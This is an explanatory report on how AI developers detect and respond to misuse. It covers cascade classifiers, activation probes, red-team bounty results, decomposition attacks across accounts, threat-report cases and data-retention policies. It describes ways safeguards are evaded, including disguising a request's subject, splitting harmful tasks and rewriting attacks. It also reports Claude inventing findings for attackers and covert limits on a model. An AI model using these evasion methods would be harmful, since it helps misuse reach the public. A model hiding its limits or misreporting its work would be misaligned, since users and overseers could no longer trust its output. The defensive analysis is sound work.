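Cunningham, Peng and colleagues warned in the earlier study that an attacker can evade a cascade by making the first stage confident that an exchange is harmless. The exchange then never reaches the second stage, which uses more compute. Setting a low threshold for escalation helps, but it means more second checks. OpenAI's two-stage system for biology, as Cunningham and colleagues describe it, first checks only whether the conversation is about biology, which is a simpler question. An attacker would have to disguise the subject to avoid the second stage, but that stage also has to process all the harmless conversations about biology, including students' homework.

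### Lower costs and fewer refusals

Cunningham and colleagues report that their final system needs 40 times less computation than their exchange classifier. This comparison favors the final system, because the exchange classifier used the most computation of any system they tested. The final system needs about 29 times less than their version of the 2025 design. Either reduction is enough to make it practical to run the safeguard on everything, and Anthropic estimates that it adds roughly 1% to the computation needed to run Claude Opus 4.

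Anthropic ran the system on live Sonnet 4.5 traffic throughout December 2025 in a shadow deployment, where a system records what it would have done without doing it. It flagged 0.05% of queries, a rate 87% lower than the 0.38% in the original 2025 paper.

But when the same researchers measured their own version of the 2025 design on live traffic, it refused only 0.073%, which makes the fall about a third. The final system refused slightly more than the exchange classifier (0.038%) and the first cascade (0.036%). The periods and the guarded models differed, so small gaps between these rates may mean little. Still, the 87% figure shouldn't be taken as the effect of the new design alone.

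Anthropic also describes the 0.05% as refusals of harmless queries, but the paper defines it as the share of all queries refused. Dangerous requests are rare, so the two rates are probably close.

### What red-teamers found

Anthropic paid outside red-teamers to attack each system, with top rewards of $25,000 to $35,000. They had to find one strategy that would get detailed answers to eight questions about chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Language models graded the answers against a checklist, and an answer counted if it met at least half as many of the criteria as one from an unguarded model. The researchers called an attack a high-risk vulnerability if it succeeded on more than five questions.

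| System | Queries | High-risk vulnerabilities | Per thousand queries | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 design | 695,000 | 13 | 0.019 | 0.010 to 0.032 |
| Exchange classifier | 226,000 | 2 | 0.009 | 0.001 to 0.032 |
| First cascade | 569,000 | 5 | 0.009 | 0.003 to 0.021 |
| Final system | 198,000 | 1 | 0.005 | 0.0001 to 0.028 |

The rates differ in the right direction, but the counts are tiny. The intervals in the last column are based on a Poisson distribution, which treats discoveries as independent rare events. Thirteen discoveries are then compatible with a true average of about 7 to 22, and dividing by 695 gives the range in the table. The exchange classifier had only two discoveries, so its range is wide and contains the entire range for the 2025 design.

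If the exchange classifier were no better than the design it replaced, it would still account for two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities found about 25% of the time by chance, given the number of queries each system received. The same calculation for the final system gives about 15%. Pooling the three newer systems gives somewhat better evidence. Together they had eight vulnerabilities in 993,000 queries, and chance alone would produce a result at least that good about 4% of the time. It is reasonable to believe that the newer systems are more robust as a group, but they can't be ranked from these data.

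The uncertainty is larger than these intervals because discoveries aren't independent. One skilled person can find several, and testers learn from their failures. The campaigns also used different models, with the 2025 design guarding Claude Sonnet 3.7 and the next two systems guarding Claude Opus 4. For the last two systems, Anthropic replaced four of the questions, gave testers the old ones for practice, and paid more for attacks that worked on every question. Those changes probably made the tests harder to withstand, so the results would understate how well the newer systems compare with the 2025 design.

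Universal jailbreaks are more alarming than partial ones. Red-teamers found four attacks that got sufficiently detailed answers to all eight questions past the 2025 design, after an average of 27 hours' work by their own account. They found one against the exchange classifier, after 100 hours. Nobody in the bounty programme found one for the first cascade. But according to a footnote in the paper, expert red-teamers outside the programme did, using automated tools and a lot of effort, so the bounty result had made the cascade look stronger than it was.

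About 1,736 hours of red-teaming on the final system produced one high-risk vulnerability, after 30 hours, and no universal jailbreak. This is encouraging, but it comes from the same kind of bounty programme that missed the cascade's weaknesses. The researchers thank the British and American government AI testing institutes and the research group FAR.AI for attacking various versions, but don't give separate results for the final one. In January 2026, Anthropic said that nobody had yet found a universal jailbreak.

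During development, ordinary software faults unrelated to the classifiers sometimes opened a way past them, and the researchers now treat reliable infrastructure as part of security. *Constitutional Classifiers++* appeared at ICLR 2026, a peer-reviewed machine-learning conference, but all its authors work for Anthropic. How well such tests predict real misuse is a separate question.

### Google's probes and the problem of long inputs

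Google DeepMind published its work on probes in the same month, after using the findings to add probes to Gemini that detect cyberattack requests. These requests are hard to detect because the same request can serve a legitimate or a harmful purpose, and they also look somewhat like everyday programming.

Kramár and colleagues used a different design from Anthropic's. They passed activations from a single layer in the middle of Gemini 2.5 Flash through a small neural network, and judged only the user's input. They trained the probes on 3,175 short examples, then tested them on kinds of input not covered in training, including prompts that averaged more than 900,000 tokens.

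The simplest probe failed on those long prompts because it averages its scores over the whole input. If a dangerous passage of 100 tokens, each scoring 5, appears among 900,000 tokens that each score −3, the overall average is −2.999, almost the same as for a harmless text. The researchers' preferred probe calculates a weighted average in every window of ten tokens and uses the highest result, so the passage still scores 5 however much text surrounds it.

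| Test inputs | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Plain linear probe | Preferred probe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless coding requests, wrongly flagged | 0.3% | 1.1% | 0.7% |
| Harmless very long inputs, wrongly flagged | 0.7% | 0.5% | 1.2% |
| Harmless security questions, wrongly flagged | 14.1% | 11.4% | 6.7% |
| Short attacks, missed | 8.6% | 13.7% | 8.6% |
| Very long attacks, missed | 6.1% | 99.1% | 3.0% |
| Attacks over several turns, missed | 13.5% | 63.3% | 26.3% |
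| Known jailbreaks, missed | 8.7% | 70.5% | 2.4% |
| Attacks rewritten to evade detection, missed | 20.7% | 47.6% | 42.5% |

The preferred probe solved the length problem and did well on known jailbreaks. It still missed a quarter of the attacks that developed over several turns, and over 40% of attacks that another model had rewritten to evade detection. Flash missed fewer of both kinds. The researchers say their techniques don't do much against attackers who adapt.

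The plain probe might have scored higher with different training. On other datasets, the same training setup produced linear probes that did clearly worse than a standard linear method from earlier work, and the researchers suspect they had tuned the setup for larger probes.

When a detector looks for the highest score, a longer text offers more chances for a false alarm. One probe that used the highest-scoring individual tokens caught every long attack but also flagged 82% of the harmless long inputs. Another solution is to train on long examples, which cut the miss rate of an attention probe, a more conventional design, from 88% to about 1% but made training 22 times as expensive.

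To compare detectors overall, the researchers combined the error rates into one figure, counting false alarms on ordinary traffic ten times as much as missed attacks. Flash scored 2.04%, the larger Gemini 2.5 Pro 2.21% and the preferred probe 2.64%. The researchers claim in one passage that a close variant of this probe outperforms all the language models, but the variant scored 2.50%, worse than both Flash and Pro. Elsewhere they call the performance "comparable", which is fairer and still impressive for a detector that costs less than a ten-thousandth as much.

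A cascade that combines the probe and the language model did better than either alone. In Google's version, the probe decides when its score is very low or very high, and Flash decides the cases in between. Error was lowest when about 8% of inputs went to Flash. Even a cascade that cost about a fiftieth as much as Flash had a lower measured error than Flash alone. Most of the uncertainty ranges overlap, so the exact ranking is doubtful, but Anthropic reached a similar design with different models and a different kind of misuse.

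The two companies' error rates aren't comparable, though. Anthropic's 1.4% comes from weapons questions in conversations cut to 20,000 tokens, shorter than those on which Google's plain probe failed. Google's tests don't show how well a probe can stop an answer partway through.

A probe that keeps its accuracy can still fail in use if the developer sets its threshold on the wrong data. *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* found that a threshold chosen on one dataset didn't carry over to another. On an independent set of prompts, the probes flagged 29% to 42% of the harmless prompts that sounded harmful. A developer therefore has to set the threshold again on its own traffic and check it when that traffic changes.

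## How can misuse be found when it is spread over many sessions and accounts?

A well-chosen threshold doesn't help when no single exchange warrants a high score. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* quotes an example that Aleah Houze, OpenAI's head of product policy, gave reporters. Someone asks about a weakness in a company's software in one conversation, and in a later one asks about remote access or what security tools can detect. Security staff routinely ask questions like these. Coming from one person, they might also be preparation for a break-in, but a detector that scores each conversation separately can't connect them.

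### Harmless parts of a harmful task

In a decomposition attack, someone splits a harmful task into harmless-looking requests and combines the answers elsewhere. *Benchmarking Mitigations Against Covert Misuse* (Brown, Sabbaghi and colleagues, 2025) measured how much this helps an attacker. The benchmark needed questions that guarded models refuse and that weak, unguarded models can't answer, since otherwise the attacker would gain nothing from the stronger model. About 1% of the 4,800 candidates passed, leaving 50 multiple-choice questions in biology.

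GPT-5 answered 1.3% of these questions correctly when asked directly, mostly because it refused. When a small unguarded model divided up the questions and combined GPT-5's answers, the pair got 50.6% right, while the best jailbreak in the study reached 18.7%. The attack raised Claude 3.5 Sonnet's score from 3% to 46%, about as much as the best jailbreak did. Some of the correct answers were lucky guesses, and the answer key is based only on agreement among several strong models. Still, refusals keep the direct score far below what guessing would give, and dividing the task removes most of that protection.

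Brown and colleagues found stateful defences promising as a remedy. These keep a user's past requests and answers and judge them together. To see why the history matters, suppose one account in 10,000 belongs to an attacker, and a certain kind of request is three times as likely to come from an attacker as from anyone else. One such request raises the chance that the account is an attacker's to about 3 in 10,000, which is too low to act on. Eight of them multiply the original odds by 3⁸, or 6,561, and raise the chance to about 40%. But if the attacker spreads the eight requests evenly over four accounts, the chance for each account is only about 0.09%.

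This calculation makes the detector look better than it is, because it treats the requests as independent. A security engineer who asks one such question will probably ask several more, so eight of them are weaker evidence than eight independent requests would be.

### Accounts that nobody can link

Sun, Zhao and colleagues (2026) prove in *Decomposition Attacks Across Unlinkable Identities* that, in the worst case, a developer can do very little about misuse spread over several accounts if it can't tell that they belong to one person. Three accounts that each request one part of a harmful task might belong to three strangers with innocent projects or to one attacker who will combine the answers. If everything the service can observe is the same in both cases, any rule it applies will treat them the same way. Understanding the requests better doesn't help, because the cases differ in what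 happens to the answers afterwards.

If attackers get only one attempt, the outcome depends on whether people with a legitimate need for the same material return on accounts the service recognises. If they do, the service can treat new accounts more strictly without blocking many of these people. But when legitimate users also arrive on new accounts, any added strictness affects them as much as the attackers. If attackers can retry and learn from what the service blocks, having recognisable users no longer gives the service an advantage.

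The researchers tested this with 91 tasks that models refuse and 11,393 harmless requests for the same pieces of functionality. They allowed a defence to block at most 1% of those harmless requests and 0.5% of unrelated traffic. None of the ten defences they tried stopped the attacks within these limits. On kinds of task that were new to a defence, at least 99% of attacks succeeded at the first attempt and all succeeded by the second.

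The setting is deliberately hard for the defender. The attacker can always get another unlinkable identity, and the service must allow or block each request immediately, without investigating or using outside information. The setting also leaves out the mistakes that real attackers make. Sun and colleagues conclude that a working defence needs something more, such as reliable links between identities or a cost for creating new ones. This is another argument for combining detection with access controls.

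### Clues in accounts, keys and outside tips

Some users reveal who they are over the life of an account. Anthropic's threat report of September 2026 describes three accounts used by people working for Iranian state propaganda bodies. The users hid their location with VPNs and foreign phone numbers, but repeatedly named their institutions and roles in conversation. Investigators matched these remarks with public sources and with the official branding on documents the users were preparing.

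Shared patterns of use can link accounts even when their registration details don't. One person in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts in rotation to produce fake political news. Each time, a custom program requested 15 headlines, three invented stories and 15 image prompts. Anthropic banned the accounts and, expecting the person to return, built detectors based on the operation's behaviour.

Misuse through stolen credentials is harder to spot because the account's history belongs to someone else. In one case, an attacker used a stolen API key for three weeks. In another, a French-speaking hacktivist used only stolen keys to run a month-long campaign against European political organisations, media and their suppliers, and broke into at least 14 of 42 targets. The hacktivist's requests were mixed in with those of the keys' owners. Detecting the intrusion requires a record of what each owner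 normally does, and the owner may be the only one who can confirm that something is wrong.

Sometimes the first clue comes from outside the AI developer. INPACT, whose All Eyes on Wagner project investigates the Russian mercenary group, tipped off Anthropic about an influence operation in the Central African Republic. Anthropic then found an account that was producing daily material for a radio station in Bangui. A developer may be able to observe such a campaign while the people behind it are still writing the material, but has to rely on others to learn where it went. The proof by Sun and colleagues excludes this kind of outside evidence, so a tip can reveal a connection that analyzing the requests alone would not.

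### An operation against about fifty organisations

The most elaborate division of work in the threat report was between AI agents, in an operation Anthropic calls GTG-10007. Anthropic attributes it to Chinese-speaking operators who probably live in Changsha, including two undergraduates. The operators used Claude to spy on roughly fifty organisations, including companies and government agencies in several regions.

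A lead agent divided the reconnaissance and the work inside networks the group had entered among many subagents running in parallel. The operators saved target lists, stolen credentials, progress notes and standing instructions so a new session could continue where the last one had stopped. Other agents looked for flaws in security products or developed malware. Thirteen more ran on a schedule to collect public documents, some from US military websites. Part of the work continued while the operators were away.

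They extracted student data from an education-technology company, reached a retailer's live systems and obtained citizens' records from a government agency in Southeast Asia. They also found several previously unknown vulnerabilities in a major security product. Anthropic describes results for only these three organisations, so the others they targeted may not have been breached.

Dividing the work this way probably makes each session look less alarming, because downloading public documents is ordinary and security researchers routinely examine software for flaws. But the saved notes that link the sessions may also help a detector, because the same targets and instructions recur across sessions. Anthropic banned the accounts and added monitoring for related activity, but it doesn't explain what first exposed the operation or how long it had been running by then. The case is therefore better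 evidence that Anthropic can reconstruct a divided operation than that it can find one quickly.

### A study of 832 banned accounts

In *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, three Anthropic employees, Guru, Moix and Klein (2026), studied 832 accounts that the company had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026. Anthropic's automated safeguards and investigators had found the accounts. The researchers summarised what each account had done and matched the summaries to MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalogue of attackers' techniques.

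They also gave each account a risk score out of 100. Up to 35 points reflect the user's intent, skill and efforts to avoid detection, up to 35 how much the model could contribute, and up to 30 the actual or potential damage. The share of accounts that scored as medium risk or higher rose from 33.5% in the first six months to 56.1% in the second.

The most common uses were preparatory. About two-thirds of the accounts used Claude to develop malware, and malware development did little to distinguish the more dangerous users from the rest. The clearest marker of a dangerous user was lateral movement, which means breaking into a network and then moving from one computer to others. Only 54 accounts used Claude for this, but their average score was 56.4, compared with 46.8 for the whole group. Stealing passwords from a compromised system and installing hidden backdoors on web servers were also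 much more common among the riskiest accounts.

The number of techniques a user employed was a poor guide to their skill or risk. According to Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), the least skilled users employed about 16 techniques on average and the most skilled about 20. The group behind an espionage campaign that Anthropic disrupted in 2025 received the maximum risk score of 100 with 30 techniques, but some low-risk accounts used more. Unlike those accounts, the group had built software around Claude that let the model carry out one stage of an attack after another with little human help. A detector has to follow the sequence of actions to notice this. Guru and colleagues report that Anthropic is developing signals for such sequences and has extended its classifiers and probes to the techniques most associated with high scores.

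The study covers only some of the accounts Anthropic banned in this period, because the others lacked enough detail to map. Skilled users who escaped notice are missing, and riskier accounts may be overrepresented because investigators had more reason to document them. The scores aren't an independent measure of danger, since they draw on Anthropic's own classifiers and Claude graded the users' technical skill. The researchers also call each account an actor, although one person had 29 accounts in the Bangladeshi operation.

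Guru and colleagues acknowledge that better detection may explain part of the rise from 33.5% to 56.1%. The ratio of riskier to less risky accounts went from about 0.50 to 1.28. For better detection to explain the whole increase, Anthropic would have had to become roughly 2.5 times better at catching and documenting the riskier accounts, relative to the others. That would be a big improvement for one year, so some of the increase is probably real. But investigators were still learning what to look for, and we can't tell from these figures how much each explanation contributed.

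### The dispute over keeping business data

Studies and investigations like these depend on records, but many business customers had contracts under which the developer kept none. Anthropic ended this arrangement for its strongest models on 9 June 2026. Its *Data retention practices for Covered Models* required those customers to let it keep prompts and answers for 30 days on every platform that offers the models. Nothing changed for consumers, because Anthropic already kept their conversations.

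Anthropic argued that some attacks become visible only across many requests, including repeated jailbreak attempts and campaigns of espionage or extortion. By default, no employee could read the data Anthropic kept. A small group of approved reviewers could open a conversation only through a controlled process, for example after an automated system had flagged it, and a log they couldn't alter recorded every access. Anthropic deleted the data after 30 days unless a system had flagged it or the law required Anthropic to keep it. A 30-day record covers all of a three-week intrusion, but only the latest part of a campaign that lasts longer than 30 days.

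CX Today's *Anthropic Drops Data Retention Requirement for Mythos and Fable 5.1* reports that banks, healthcare providers and law firms couldn't use the models on these terms. Some have rules about who may read privileged legal material or drug-safety reports. A company that lets another supplier store its data may also have to notify its own customers and change its contracts. In an August risk report quoted by Axios, Anthropic predicted that the retention rule would be unpopular and might damage its business, especially if competitors didn't adopt one too. It still called the rule essential for detecting sophisticated attacks.

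OpenAI did not follow, and on 19 August it previewed Private Safety Processing, described in its *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026). The customer stores the content, or OpenAI stores it encrypted with keys the customer controls. Automated systems look for patterns across related interactions. If they find one, OpenAI learns only its category and severity and can decide whether to enforce its rules. The customer gets the full alert and may share the content with OpenAI to appeal or help an investigation.

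"Zero data retention" is therefore a slightly misleading name, since somebody has to keep the data. Sanchit Vir Gogia, an analyst at Greyhound Research, says in CBINEWS's *OpenAI新增AI安全层，在不保留企业数据的前提下检测滥用* (2026) that a system can't detect behaviour over time unless it retains some information. The promise also has a legal exception, under which OpenAI keeps images flagged as possible child sexual abuse material for manual review and reporting, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI previews Private Safety Processing to keep zero data retention*.

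In September Anthropic announced its own alternative, Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, designed with more than 100 customers. According to Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers*, companies can keep the data in their own cloud storage under their own keys, while Anthropic's automated systems analyse a rolling window of traffic. Alerts go to the customer. Until the new system was ready, Anthropic let eligible customers use Fable 5 and Fable 5.1 with no retention, giving up most of its ability to connect their requests over time. It had described retention as essential only weeks before, and commercial pressure is the most likely explanation for the change.

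The public beta followed in November. Help Net Security's *Anthropic wants to catch rogue AI activity without retaining your data* reports that each alert produces a record, containing no prompts or answers, that the customer's security team can load into its usual monitoring software. The system looks for both deliberate misuse and agents that exceed their users' intentions. On Amazon Bedrock and Google's cloud, the cloud provider runs the safeguards, and the data stays within the provider's environment.

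| | Anthropic's 30-day retention | OpenAI's Private Safety Processing | Anthropic's Enterprise Frontier Safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who holds the data? | Anthropic, or the cloud provider on some platforms | The customer, or OpenAI in encrypted form | The customer, in its own cloud storage |
| Who holds the keys? | Anthropic or the cloud provider, unless an eligible customer opts to manage them | The customer | The customer |
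| Who sees an alert? | Anthropic | The customer sees all of it; OpenAI sees category and severity | The customer |
| Who can read what was flagged? | Approved reviewers | The customer, and OpenAI if the customer shares it | The customer |
| Who acts on it? | Anthropic | OpenAI can enforce its rules; the customer can investigate and appeal | The customer investigates and responds |

The last column applies to customers that have turned on all the options, which Anthropic lets companies choose separately. In August Gogia said the companies differed over evidence, with Anthropic wanting enough content to investigate a case and OpenAI wanting the customer to hold the case and the developer to hold the alert. With Enterprise Frontier Safeguards, at least as Anthropic has described it, Anthropic now leaves both the case and the alert to the customer, while OpenAI keeps a limited signal that it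 can act on.

### What the developer can no longer read

Either system should be compared with what these customers would otherwise accept. Many would have refused data retention, leaving only checks on individual requests. Automated monitoring over time clearly improves on that, even if no employee of the developer ever reads an alert.

For some problems the customer is also the better judge. A bank's security team can ask an engineer whether they started a scan at three in the morning, and it can disable a stolen key immediately. But Help Net Security's *Anthropic’s Enterprise Frontier Safeguards lets your Claude logs stay in your cloud* observes that the customer now has to staff the alert queue, and a company that ignores the queue gets little protection.

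The arrangement works much less well if the customer is misusing the model. A dishonest company would receive the warning about its own behaviour, and an employee who runs both the AI tools and the security monitoring might receive the warning about theirs. OpenAI can still restrict the account based on its limited signal, but it may have to act without knowing what happened. It can't tell an attack from an authorised test that looks like one using only a category and a severity level. The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to monitor for AI misuse* noted in August that OpenAI had given few details on how it would handle false positives.

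OpenAI promised a technical white paper for September, but none appears to be public as of late November. Neither company appears to have published error rates for its system. Precision will be harder to estimate than before, because only customers can now read what the detector flagged. Anthropic also doesn't use the stored conversations to train its classifiers. Unless customers report their findings, the developer may not learn that a detector keeps making the same mistake, or that an attacker has adopted a new method. Guru and colleagues could not have done their study if they had seen only a category and a severity for each account.

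In the summary of his talk *Improving Safety with Privacy*, Sai Deep Tetali, who leads the OpenAI team building this infrastructure, proposes encryption and remote attestation so that customers don't have to rely on a promise about who can read their data. Remote attestation is a way to prove which software a machine is running. Tetali lists software updates, incidents and appeals among the remaining challenges. An update complicates this proof because it changes the software the customer has checked.

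Separate storage may also hide connections between customers. The French-speaking hacktivist used keys stolen from several owners, so each owner's records would show only part of the campaign. A developer with all the records could search them for shared targets and tools. Neither OpenAI nor Anthropic said in its announcement whether its automated system can make that comparison when each customer keeps its own data.

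## What happens after a detector fires?

A developer's response to an alert can range from stopping one answer to withdrawing a model from everyone. In between, the developer can pass the request to a weaker model, have a person review it, warn the user, slow or ban the account, tell victims or the police, or repair the safeguard that failed. Developers mostly reserve the harsher responses for cases they have examined closely, because most alerts are false.

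### The arithmetic of false alarms

In an illustrative example, a service handles 100 million exchanges, of which 100 are dangerous. Its detector has a recall of 95% and a false positive rate of 0.05%, close to the share of live traffic that Anthropic's newest classifier system flagged. The detector therefore flags 95 dangerous exchanges and about 50,000 harmless ones. If every flag came from a different account and the developer banned them all, it would ban more than 500 innocent users for each dangerous one.

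Suppose a second check keeps 90% of the true alarms and only 1% of the false ones.

| | Dangerous | Harmless | Share that is dangerous |
|---|---|---|---|
| All exchanges | 100 | 99,999,900 | 0.0001% |
| After the first check | 95 | about 50,000 | 0.2% |
| After the second check | about 86 | about 500 | 15% |

The second check drops nine or ten dangerous exchanges from the list, but it makes human review practical. A reviewer who spent ten minutes on each flag would need about 8,350 hours for the first list and fewer than 100 for the second. The 1% figure may be optimistic, though, because the harmless exchanges that reach the second check have already set off one detector.

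Whether a response is worthwhile depends on how often the flags are right and on what a mistake costs. If *p* is the share of flags that are correct, *B* the harm that a response prevents in a dangerous case and *C* the harm it does to an innocent user, the developer should respond when

*p* × *B* > (1 − *p*) × *C*

After the first check, *B* has to be more than about 526 times *C*. That is plausible for stopping an answer, which delays an innocent user by a few minutes and might keep someone from getting a weapon. After the second check, *B* only has to be more than about six times *C*, which might justify a temporary restriction. The second check would still be a poor basis for calling the police, because they would visit about six innocent people for each dangerous one.

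The table orders the responses roughly by severity.

| Response | Who usually decides | How fast | Cost of a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stop the answer | Software | Before or during the answer | A harmless request fails |
| Use a weaker model | Software | Before or during the answer | The user gets a worse answer |
| Human review | Software selects the case and staff judge it | After the exchange | Staff read a private conversation |
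| Warn the user or limit the account | Staff, with software | Usually after review | Legitimate work slows down |
| Ban the account | Staff, with software | As soon as they find a serious breach | An innocent user loses access |
| Tell victims or police | Investigators, sometimes with outside experts | During or after an investigation | Police may detain someone harmless |
| Repair the safeguard | Researchers and engineers | Days to months | The new version may block more harmless requests |
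| Withdraw the model | The company or a government | Immediately, once decided | Every user loses the model |

### Stopping or downgrading an answer

Software handles the first two responses on its own because the user is waiting. A single mistake does little harm, so a developer can tolerate many of them. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) explains that the company deliberately made the model's cybersecurity classifiers block some requests that are probably harmless. With this extra strictness, which the company calls a safety margin, a minor jailbreak may unlock only harmless material. The mistakes still add up, especially for programmers, whose routine work can trigger the same false alarm repeatedly.

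When a request to Fable 5 is blocked, Anthropic notifies the user and sends the request to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8. This makes blocking less disruptive, because the user may still get a useful answer. The fallback is safe only if the weaker model can't do the dangerous part of the task or has good enough safeguards of its own.

One case in Anthropic's September 2026 threat report offers some evidence that steering people towards weaker models helps. A researcher planning experiments on how bird flu adapts to mammals exchanged thousands of messages with Claude over several weeks. Because classifiers blocked this work on the stronger models, the researcher used Claude Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, two of the weakest. Anthropic estimates that these models gave mainly clerical help with data analysis and study design. In another case, a platform used a competitor's more permissive model for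 requests that Claude would refuse, and no fallback by Anthropic could have prevented that.

Users also need to know when they are getting less than they asked for. The day after Fable 5's launch, *Anthropic walks back covert capability limits on Claude Fable 5* (Goldman, 2026) reported that Anthropic was withdrawing hidden limits on the model. AI researchers and developers had accused the company of "secret sabotage". Keeping a limit secret may stop an attacker from adapting to it, but it can also lead an honest researcher to trust a result that the developer has deliberately made worse.

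Rerouting can also be meant to improve the response. In October 2025 OpenAI announced that it would send sensitive parts of ChatGPT conversations to GPT-5 Instant, which it expected to respond more helpfully, according to BGR's *OpenAI Monitors ChatGPT Chats To Keep Everyone Safe*. ChatGPT would name the active model if the user asked. That is weaker notice than Fable 5's message, because a user who doesn't suspect a switch has no reason to ask.

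### Reviewing and banning accounts

A person can consider context that a classifier may misread. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (2026) describes how trained reviewers examine a flagged exchange along with the surrounding conversation and the user's behaviour over time. They can dismiss the flag, pass the case on for closer investigation or decide that the user broke the rules. If the breach warrants a ban, OpenAI aims to revoke access immediately, ban the user's other accounts and detect attempts to open new ones. For lesser breaches, it can warn the user or limit access, depending on the severity and any earlier violations.

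Users lose some privacy in a review even when the reviewer reaches the right decision. OpenAI limits what its reviewers can open and binds them to confidentiality. When business customers hold their own alerts, their security teams have to do much of this work.

Banned users can return through other accounts. The Chinese technology company Alibaba used fraudulent accounts to train its own models on Claude's answers, according to Anthropic. When Anthropic banned one set of nearly 5,000 accounts, Alibaba quickly moved its traffic to a second set. A ban also can't remove what users have already obtained from the model. Anthropic banned a group in Yemen that had used Claude to write guidance software for rockets, but by then the group had built a simulation toolkit that works without Claude.

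Developers try to ban people rather than single accounts. Anthropic counts a weapons operation as disrupted when it has banned every account it can link to the people involved. One Russian team that used Claude to develop software for attack drones had nine accounts, eight of which it used only for ordinary freelance work. Banning all nine makes sense if one team controls them, but if Anthropic links an account to the team by mistake, it could ban someone who had nothing to do with the drone work.

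Appeals are the main remedy for a wrongful ban. The policy in OpenAI's *Transparency & content moderation* lets users appeal by email or through customer support, and OpenAI reverses the action if the appeal succeeds. Under the policy, OpenAI "may" explain its reasons but doesn't have to, and there is no deadline for a decision. A detailed explanation could teach an attacker what to avoid next time, but an innocent user can hardly explain the conversation that caused the ban without knowing which one it was.

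Even careful reviewers would ban some innocent people. If they cleared 95% of the 500 harmless cases in the example, they would ban 25 users by mistake. The number of successful appeals would probably understate these mistakes, because some users would give up or open another account.

### Ten days of investigation

Closing an account may not be enough when the user has already broken into someone else's systems. Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) describes a case from mid-September 2025, in which a group was using Claude Code, a programming agent, to spy on companies and government agencies. Anthropic calls the group GTG-1002 and considers it to be sponsored by the Chinese state.

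The operators had deceived Claude about the purpose of the work and split it into technical tasks that each looked legitimate. This let them start the campaign before Anthropic noticed, but their sustained activity eventually triggered detection. At its peak, the operation sent thousands of requests, several per second. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80% to 90% of the tactical work, while people chose the targets and approved the main steps, such as moving from reconnaissance to a break-in.

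Anthropic spent the next ten days working out how far the operation extended. It banned accounts as it found them, notified affected organisations where it considered this appropriate, and shared information with the authorities. Its investigators used Claude to analyse the large amount of data. Banning each account as it is found limits the damage early, but it may warn the operators before investigators find the rest.

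The group targeted about 30 organisations, and Anthropic confirmed a handful of successful intrusions. In one case, Claude extracted password data and account details from a database and created a hidden user account for later access. There is also evidence that the operators passed their access on to other teams. Banning the group from Claude would not remove the hidden account, so the victim needed to know about it.

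Claude's unreliability also hindered the operators, separately from Anthropic's safeguards. The model often overstated its findings and sometimes invented them, for instance by claiming to have passwords that didn't work. The operators had to check its results, which made the automation less useful. A more reliable model would provide less of this accidental protection against misuse.

The investigation lasted ten days, but the victims may have been exposed for a longer or shorter time. Anthropic hasn't given the date of the first intrusion or said when it warned each victim. It later improved its cybersecurity classifiers and began developing a system to detect autonomous attacks earlier.

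### Responding when intent is unclear

Stealing a company's password data leaves little doubt about intent, but a scientist's request for help with a grant application may not reveal it. The scientist may not even know whether the work serves a weapons programme. Anthropic recently searched 30 days of activity linked to the institutions of states it considers adversarial and found roughly 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, although some could also have had harmful uses. Scripps News, carrying a CNN report, described the whole group as potentially concerning, which overstates Anthropic's finding.

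Anthropic also published five cases that it had investigated in more detail. In one, from May 2026, a classifier blocked a request for help with a grant application to study mutations that make the chikungunya virus more transmissible and better at evading immunity. Investigators looked further even though the request had been blocked, because the application described civilian research that was to take place at a military institute. They found a platform that gave dozens of life scientists access to Claude from countries where Anthropic doesn't offer it.

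The company banned the associated accounts, worked with partners to shut down the networks that supplied access, and notified other affected AI developers and government authorities. The operator was back within days, so the ban did little to disrupt the scientists' work, whether it was harmless or dangerous.

In the other cases, the classifiers allowed some of the work. One user had Claude Opus 5 draft a complete grant application on orthopoxviruses, the family that includes smallpox, in about an hour. The classifiers allowed it because the proposal was explicitly about weakening a virus. Two other researchers worked on venoms and toxins that could lead to medicines or poisons. The classifier allowed most of this work too, because Anthropic had designed it to stop novices from making known biological weapons.

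Anthropic banned those two researchers for using Claude in an unsupported region, so it didn't have to decide whether they meant any harm. It doesn't claim that any of the scientists did, and it withheld their names and institutions because identifying them could put them at risk. Relying on the regional rule makes sense when a company has good evidence of a violation and only suspicions about the purpose, but it would not work for the same research in a country where Anthropic offers Claude. For users there, Anthropic proposes vetting and data retention.

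### Deciding when to call the police

On 10 February 2026, an 18-year-old killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. OpenAI had banned the attacker's ChatGPT account eight months earlier. OpenAI's vice president of global policy wrote to Canada's AI minister that an automated system had flagged the account in June 2025 and sent it to human reviewers (O'Leary, 2026). The reviewers concluded that the user had broken the rules but found no "credible and imminent planning", OpenAI's threshold for a police referral. Staff debated whether to contact the police anyway, according to TechCrunch's *OpenAI debated calling police about suspected Canadian shooter's chats* (2026).

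The detector and the ban both worked as OpenAI intended, but the company still missed the most important part of the case. The ban also didn't keep the attacker off ChatGPT. Despite having a system for recognising banned users who returned, OpenAI found the attacker's second account only after the attacker's name became public.

OpenAI set a high threshold because it worried that a police visit could distress the account holder, Seekyoursounds reported. But someone who is planning violence may never tell a chatbot the target, the means and the date. OpenAI has since made its criteria more flexible on this point, and mental health and behavioural experts help with difficult cases. O'Leary says that if the company found the account today, it would refer it to the police.

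OpenAI was also slow to share what it knew after the attack. The provincial government says company representatives didn't mention the account when they met its officials the next day, at a meeting arranged before the attack. OpenAI asked for contact details for the federal police a day after the meeting. It has promised to set up a direct contact with Canadian police.

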